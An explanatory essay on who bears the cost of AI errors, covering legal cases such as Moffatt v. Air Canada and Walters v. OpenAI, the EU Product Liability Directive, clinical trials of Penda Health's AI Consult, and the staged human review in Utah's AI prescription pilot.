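The opposing side in a court case benefits from finding mistakes in a filing. A consultant's report usually has no reader with that incentive, so its errors may go unnoticed until someone takes an interest in checking it.

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report reviewing the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte wrote the report under a contract worth about A$440,000. Newsday (2025) reports that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, pointed out the errors. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a commercial service for running OpenAI's models.

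Deloitte presumably saved an unknown amount of staff time. If its fee was fixed, the firm kept the saving. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, so the government still paid roughly A$343,000. Rudge, whose checking led to the refund, was not a party to the contract.

It is hard to say whether the government lost out overall. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department also said that the substance stood. If so, the government got the advice it wanted for less than the agreed price. But readers use references to check findings, and anyone who looked up the invented ones would have found nothing. If the errors had reached the recommendations, they could also have harmed people on welfare, who had no say in the contract. Fortune also reported invented research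 in a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, and at that time there was no public information about a refund.

KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, had a similar embarrassment in June 2026. Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar that one of the firm's publications about AI was full of hallucinations, and relayed a warning from GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, that invented citations were on the rise. The firm benefits from any time saved in writing such a report. When a firm gives its research away, no client can demand a refund, so the firm risks its reputation and readers bear the remaining harm. Someone who copies a false reference into her own work may not find out until one of her readers tries to look it up.

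### How law moves the loss

If no legal rule applies, whoever relied on the error bears the loss. The law can shift that loss to the deployer or the model's developer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case from 2024, the deployer had to pay for its chatbot's error. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as if it were a separate legal person. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt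 about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada had saved staff time by letting a chatbot answer customers, so the ruling made the company that gained from the chatbot also bear the loss from its error. Moffatt still had to find the error, keep a screenshot and bring a claim over a few hundred dollars, and many customers would have given up. A deployer that pays only those who complain will underestimate the harm its errors do, and so will spend too little on checking. The decision does not bind other courts, but it rests on ordinary negligence law, which many countries share in some form.

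Developers have defended themselves more successfully. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist doubted the claim, checked it and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI before the case went to trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part and that he had no recoverable damages. The journalist's check had protected both Walters and OpenAI. If the journalist had published the claim, Walters would have had a real injury to show and could have sued the journalist too.

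The EU is about to make some claims against developers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

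The rules also limit how far a developer can blame the reviewer. If a defect and another person's mistake both contribute to an injury, the developer still owes the injured person full compensation. Suppose a defective drafting tool writes instructions for a patient to take her methotrexate daily, and a nurse misses the error. The developer could not reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the nurse, though it might recover some of the money from the clinic. The patient's own carelessness can reduce her compensation.

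The directive would not cover much of the harm described in this section. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Affable's lost lawsuit, the Australian government's fee and Moffatt's fare are purely financial losses, so those who bore them would have to rely on other law.

Even a physical injury might not qualify. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the old rules, the EU's highest court decided in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product although it had printed dangerous health advice. A columnist had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when he meant minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is also just information.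 A patient could reply that the software is a product, and that it is defective because it keeps producing such answers. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive, because the directive does not apply to anything already on the market.

### Do disclaimers shift responsibility?

Many AI products carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. Such warnings helped OpenAI in the Walters case, where the judge cited them as a reason the journalist should not have believed the output. A warning helps most when the user can check the answer and has reason to doubt it.

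Air Canada was in a weaker position because its chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own rules and linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant ones, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clearly worded disclaimer would have worked.

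Under the EU directive, a developer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A warning can affect the level of safety people may expect, but it can't by itself make a defective product legally safe. Businesses have more freedom to divide losses among themselves, so a clinic and its software supplier could agree on which of them ultimately pays if a patient sues. The patient would still have a claim.

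Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* advises companies to use disclaimers and to have a qualified person review important output. The law firm thinks a business is likely to be responsible for what its AI tells people when the AI acts on its behalf. It cites a New York City chatbot that advised people to do illegal things. A business owner who followed the advice could have been fined, and a disclaimer on the chatbot would have helped the city more than the owner.

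A disclaimer can protect a company from some claims while doing little to prevent the harm. A notice on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, and people soon stop reading it. If the clinic adds "this reply may contain errors" to every message, it asks the patient, who wrote because she did not know how often to take the tablets, to do a check that its own nurses find difficult. A line telling her to compare the dose with the label on the box, and to phone if they differ, would give her a check she can do.

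## Has putting an error-prone system to use made people better off?

Experiments with planted errors measure how often models and reviewers go wrong, but not whether patients end up healthier. To find that out, researchers have to use a system with some patients, give others ordinary care and follow both groups. Two studies did this with the same tool at Penda Health, which runs affordable clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and appeared to make fewer mistakes, but neither study showed that their patients did better.

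### A model that checks the clinician

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and often no doctor to consult. In the methotrexate example, the model writes and the nurse reviews. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses these roles. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When the officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the symptoms or the prescription, the software sends her notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, with instructions that summarise the relevant guidelines. The response usually arrives within three seconds, in one of three colours:

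- *Green* means the model found no problem.
- *Yellow* means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- *Red* means a possible danger. The officer has to acknowledge the alert before she continues, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed that he had a heart defect.

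A wrong alert may do less harm than a wrong draft because it affects the patient only if the officer acts on it. If the officer ignores it, the patient gets the care the officer had already chosen, just as they would have without the alert. An error in a draft reaches the patient unless a nurse catches it. For example, if reviewers caught a third of 20 wrong drafts, about 13 would reach patients, but if officers followed a fifth of 20 wrong alerts, only four would affect anyone's care.

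That advantage disappears if officers follow wrong advice more readily. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave several paragraphs of advice when an officer clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Officers acted on it, at least in part, in 67 of those 115 visits (58%). At that rate, 20 wrong alerts would affect about 12 patients, almost as many as the wrong drafts would. Officers were less likely to accept help. In 547 visits their first notes already contained a safety concern, and the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 (22%).

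The gap between 58% and 22% probably overstates how gullible the officers were. An audit of the cases rated as major concerns found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the officer had already chosen. Accepting an endorsement takes no effort, and the patient gets the same care as without the model. The reviewers found no patient harmed by the advice.

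A checker can also do harm by giving false reassurance. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate visits at Penda and compared their ratings with the model's final colour. The physicians found an error in the diagnosis in 20.5% of cases where its final colour was green and 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. The colours are therefore informative, but an officer who took green to mean that her treatment was right would be mistaken about a third of the time.

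### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579.) Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult, which produced groups of 57 with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of all four kinds:

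| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The paper also reports one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together, the figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the physicians' standards, roughly half the patients still received flawed treatment when the clinician had AI Consult.

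The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer would seem to have made one fewer error. This could help explain why errors in history-taking fell the most. The physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error, with agreement scores of only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

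OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating make it harder for these conflicts of interest to affect the result, but they don't prevent a company from choosing a measure on which its product is likely to do well.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where the software recorded the alerts without showing them. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share of visits with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20%.

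Better records did not come with a clear improvement in health. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached about 39% of them. Among the patients reached, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' reports can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

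Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI Consult, where the software had raised several red alerts that were hidden from clinicians. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group, where the model had recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw that alert, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. Penda's reviewers found no report in which the model's advice had created a new danger, but staff would be unlikely to report a harm they had not connected with the advice.

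### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a more independent team began a larger test of patient outcomes at Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing whose clinicians had AI Consult.

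The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted, also without knowing which group each case was in.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two authors held stock options in Penda and that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but OpenAI had no part in the study.

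Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), so the raw failure rate was slightly lower with ordinary care. The main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, and its result favoured AI instead. It gave an *odds ratio* of 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were 23% lower in the AI group.

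This can happen when the two groups have different mixes of patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, and the officers in each group did not see equal numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

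| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 24 of 800 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

AI does better at each clinic but looks worse overall because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. The article does not explain the reversal in the real data, but the uneven patient numbers are a likely cause. Differences between busy and less busy officers could also have contributed.

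Neither figure shows a difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the odds of failure almost in half or raising them slightly. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4, which would probably be wider if it accounted for the similarity between patients of the same officer. The adjusted estimate amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

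The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The AI group had eight more failures than the control group, and the 23% is an adjusted estimate of the reduction in the odds of failure.

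The records improved again. In 2,000 visits that the family doctors reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI. But specific decisions hardly changed. Among patients with a high fever, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI and 79% without it. The trial also found no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement, but the notes may also have improved more than the care did.

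Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each would cost $8 to prevent. At the unfavourable end of the range, the model would cause one extra failure per 1,000 patients for the same $40. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, which would more than cover the cost of running the model, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff.

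Clinicians' time could matter much more. In the 2025 study, a typical visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, or about 57 extra hours per 1,000 visits. In the trial, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

### What officers did with the alerts

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

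Most of the unjustified decisions seem to have come from neglecting good advice. Of the 716, at most 82 involved an alert that the doctors had not rated safe and appropriate, and in at most 195 the officer followed the advice fully. That leaves at least 439 in which the officer followed good advice only partly or not at all, and the doctors thought she was wrong to do so. These are false rejections, like those of the American doctors in NOHARM who left out a model's good suggestions.

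The alerts contained about 22 good pieces of advice for every bad one. If officers had followed them all, the bad advice would have cancelled the benefit only if it did, on average, about 22 times as much harm as the good advice did good. That is possible, because an appropriate alert can make little difference to the patient, while a dangerous one could kill. A clinic that wants officers to follow more alerts should therefore find out how much harm the unsafe 4.2% could do.

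Officers may have had reasons that the doctors could not see in the notes. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late. One clinician said that the tool marked injections red even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Others asked for advice that took account of which drugs were available locally. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

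The trial offered officers no extra incentive to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked them in the earlier study. The trial's results may therefore be a better guide to what happens when a clinic installs such software without encouraging staff to use it.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, who co-authored the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. For example, a child with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic has had poor care, but she will usually be well within two weeks.

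The two Penda studies give a rough idea of how small the change might be. Physicians found treatment errors in about 570 of every 1,000 visits without AI, but treatment failed within 14 days for only about 20 patients in 1,000. Even if treatment errors caused every one of those failures, only one error in 28 would have led to a failure. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If those were as likely to cause a failure as the average error, preventing them would avoid at most 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, whereas Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a reduction of 10.

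The true benefit could be larger than the measured one if the alerts prevented the most dangerous errors, as in the case of the boy with the heart defect. Some of the benefit could also appear only after the 14-day trial ended, since untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke years later. Unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria, which can harm people who never visited the clinic.

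The comparison may also have hidden some of the benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same buildings and could pick up ideas from each other. Penda had offered the first version of AI Consult since February 2024, so some officers in the control group had probably learned from it already. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first attempt drew a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. If officers in the control group kept such habits after losing access to the tool, they would have made fewer mistakes than clinicians who had never used it. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, and a clinic with weaker supervision might have more to gain.

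### How many patients would a trial need?

The size of trial needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. Using the trial's own planning assumptions, a standard formula gives approximately:

patients needed = 26 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The 26 is based on an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and it allows for similarity between patients of the same officer and the loss of 10% of patients during follow-up.

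| Outcome | Without AI, per 1,000 | With AI, per 1,000 | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 20 | 10 | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 20 | 15 | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 20 | 17.5 | 153,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 4 | 3 | 181,000 |
| Death | 0.6 | 1.2 | 130,000 |

The researchers aimed for 9,000 patients, a little more than the figure in the first row. The last two rows use rates close to those in the trial, where six patients died. Even if AI doubled the number of deaths, a trial would need about 130,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to show a meaningful difference. After two outside academics estimated the numbers, the team decided not to extend the trial.

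The article's summary calls the tool "safe", but the discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. Reviewers attributed none of the hospital admissions or deaths among the 4,693 patients to AI, though the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so the trial's result is consistent with the tool seriously harming as many as 250 patients a year. It is also hard to attribute a death to the tool when its error was failing to show an alert.

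### Choosing an outcome that a trial can measure

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcomes to measure. Researchers can more easily link a model to outcomes close to its use, such as the quality of a clinical note, but outcomes such as death matter more to patients.

Studying seriously ill patients is one way to measure deaths without enrolling 100,000 people. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of many kinds of AI, includes a study of 6,848 Americans with pneumonia. Deaths within 30 days fell by 38% when clinicians had a decision support system. The review does not describe the system as a language model, so we can infer little about AI Consult from this result. But it shows that decision support can come with a measurable fall in deaths where deaths are common.

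Researchers can also measure something that varies at every visit. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two busy hospitals in western China. PreA asked waiting patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist, and analysed results for 2,069 of them.

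Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the reports, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. A trial of this size could detect that saving because every consultation provides a measurement of time. A difference in treatment failures would be harder to detect because treatment fails for only a few patients in a hundred.

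Patients who used PreA alone also rated communication with the specialist as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44, though they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated the usefulness of PreA's reports at 3.69, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports, but the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex, so the comparison was bound to favour PreA.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's suggestions. They trained a program to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, and it did little better than chance. Specialists also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in each group. These results are mild evidence against automation bias, but they also give no sign that PreA improved specialists' decisions. The researchers did not measure whether patients recovered,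 so shorter consultations could have led to worse outcomes that the study missed.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tests whether specially designed AI agents prepare American patients for an appointment better than a simpler chatbot does. Every group uses AI, so the study can show which kind works better but not whether patients are better off than they would be without AI.

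The largest benefit of saving time may go to people outside these trials. Specialists who took part in the PreA trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not. The specialists were not assigned to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If PreA caused the increase, each specialist saw about four more people per shift. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that AI's biggest effect may be on access to care. Neither trial could measure how much access helps people who would otherwise have seen nobody, because both enrolled only people who had already reached a clinic or hospital.

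## When can human review be reduced or removed?

At Penda Health and in the PreA trial, clinicians still made every decision. To save more time, a clinic has to send some of the model's output before anyone has approved it. Staff can check every reply before the patient sees it, check every reply afterward, or check only a random sample.

### What a later check can still prevent

Marks & Clerk, a firm of intellectual property lawyers, points out that an audit after the fact can reveal a recurring problem but may not undo the harm to a particular person. How much it can undo depends on how fast the harm happens:

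harm prevented per output = error rate × share reviewed × catch rate × harm still avoidable when the review takes place

Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 replies, 20 are wrong, and its nurses catch half of the errors they review. If a reply tells a patient to take methotrexate daily, a nurse who reads it a week later may find that the patient has already taken seven weeks' worth of tablets. A patient who uses an unsuitable acne cream will probably get sore skin, which should recover when she stops using it. The table gives invented values for the two cases.

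| | Wrong methotrexate dose | Unsuitable acne cream |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per error | 500 | 20 |
| Share of harm still avoidable after a week | 20% | 90% |
| Harm prevented by checking all replies first | 5,000 | 200 |
| Harm prevented by checking all replies a week later | 1,000 | 180 |
| Harm prevented by checking 10% a week later | 100 | 18 |

Moving the check to the following week loses four fifths of its value for methotrexate and a tenth for the cream. Patients get their replies sooner, but reading every reply still takes the nurses just as long. The nurses' work falls only if they read a sample of the replies, which leaves most patients without any check.

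A sample is more useful for measuring how often errors happen. In SNAP, the US food benefit programme, state auditors investigate a random sample of households each month, and the federal government uses their findings to estimate each state's error rate (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Because the audits happen after benefits are paid, some states also ask experienced staff to check selected cases before payment.

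Chohlas-Wood simulated ways of choosing cases for review, including a statistical model that ranks households by risk and an AI that flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. The simulation assumed that reviewers take 10 minutes to search one part of a case and have a 50% chance of fixing the errors there. It also assumed that checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes, that 80% of flags are genuine and that reviewers correct the error in 80% of the genuine ones. An hour spent on flags then fixes about 12 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 7.7 errors. If one part in five contained an error, an hour of searching would fix only 6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

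In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. That result depends on the AI working as well as the simulation assumed, and nobody has yet measured whether it does. The AI also can't flag income that an applicant never mentioned, so an agency that checked only flagged cases would miss those errors.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

Utah is testing a gradual move from full review to sampling. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began using an AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state. Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI recommends a treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

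| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

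Published accounts of the Utah pilot differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports the company's version. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600.

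To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance just by waiting. Because of the stages' minimum lengths, sampling cannot begin before 28 December 2026, and the pilot ends in October 2027.

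### What 100 cases can prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)^100. At an error rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%, so a clean run rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. For n cases, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

This assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only a third of errors, as the doctors editing patient messages did on average, then finding none shows only that the rate of noticed errors is below 3%, and the true rate could be as high as 9%.

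| Cases with no error found | Highest likely error rate if reviewers catch all errors | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Having two physicians helps if they miss different errors. If each independently catches a third of the errors, together they catch 5/9, and the limit after 100 cases is about 5%. If they miss the same errors, the limit stays at 9%.

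A system can pass the pilot with 95 agreements in 100 cases, though, and its true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. With so few cases, passing is also partly a matter of luck. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would still fall short of 95 out of 100 about one time in five, and a system with a true rate of 92% would pass almost one time in five. The state's general description of such pilots mentions "hundreds of cases" before a company can advance, which would make the test more reliable.

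Physicians can also agree with the AI when it is wrong. They are approving a prescription that the AI has already written, so they may anchor on it, as people did in other experiments. The company could reduce this by having them choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. It would also help to know how often two physicians independently choose the same treatment. If they did so only 85% of the time, a 95% agreement rate with the AI would suggest that the physicians were deferring to it.

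The first stage can also end before anyone knows whether the treatments worked. Acne creams often take two or three months to have their full effect, but the stage can last as little as four weeks.

A run of cases without problems is even weaker evidence against rare, serious harm. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous reaction, the chance of seeing no such reactions would be about 90% among the first 100 patients and about 55% among the first 600.

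### What a 10% sample can find

Once physicians review only a 10% sample, there is a 90% chance that an isolated error will not be reviewed unless the patient reports a problem. Sampling is better at finding recurring errors. If a software update caused the AI to overlook a certain allergy, the chance that the sample would include at least one of the k affected patients is 1 − 0.9^k, which reaches 95% once 29 patients have received the wrong prescription. If physicians recognise the error in only a third of the cases they see, the chance of detecting it doesn't reach 95% until 89 patients have received the wrong prescription.

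How much a sample can prove depends on the number of cases in it, so 10% can be plenty or far too little:

| Prescriptions per month | Cases reviewed | Highest likely error rate if reviewers find no errors and catch all | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 14% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

A small service would do better to review a fixed number of cases each month than a fixed percentage. It can combine samples from several months only if the model, the model's instructions and the service's patients stay much the same.

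A total can also hide a risky group, as Utah's earlier pilot showed. Since October 2025 the state has let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The original agreement allowed the AI to renew prescriptions without waiting for a physician's approval after the first 250 in total, little more than one per drug. Routine blood pressure tablets could have made up most of the 250, and those renewals would not have shown whether the AI was safe with drugs that are more dangerous to renew. The state changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart medicine that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

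### How a short list limits harm

Because the acne pilot has so few cases, it relies more on limiting what the AI can do than on proving that the AI is accurate. The AI can only choose from approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

Under the break-even rule, if doing nothing has a value of zero, an AI that is right 95% of the time does more good than harm as long as a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 90%, the limit is 9 times. The harm from an unsuitable cream could easily fall below both limits, but a methotrexate error that does 50 times as much harm as a right answer does good exceeds both. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy chooses what to test, it is similarly less willing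 to allow a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or if the harm would be harder to undo.

Fixed rules also send some patients to a human, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. These rules work even when a reviewer is inattentive, but they require accurate information. A patient may not know she is pregnant, and if the AI underestimates the severity of her acne from a photograph, the rule for severe cases won't apply.

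The list limits what the AI can prescribe, but the AI could still miss that a patient's spots are a sign of another disease. Prescribing a harmless cream could then delay the diagnosis. The weekly check-ins reduce this risk because the company refers patients who aren't improving to a clinician. Needless use of the antibiotic clindamycin would also add to resistance.

If a severe adverse event occurs, the company has to report it to the state within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians. The company knows who received each prescription and can contact them, so a later check can still help patients who got the wrong treatment.

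### Answers that go straight to the public

Chatbots and search engines answer questions on almost any subject without anyone reviewing the answers first. Their answers aren't limited to a short permitted list, and the companies that run them often have no way to tell readers about a mistake.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, is one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries questioned the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major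 accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

The 20% figure is the closest of these to a rate of wrong output. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because the assistants compete with them for readers. The answers also date from mid-2025, so current models may do better.

Search summaries did better in a test with a narrower definition of error. For *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi ran the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA through Google and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. SimpleQA's developers chose questions that were difficult for models, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be lower. But even a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong summaries per million.

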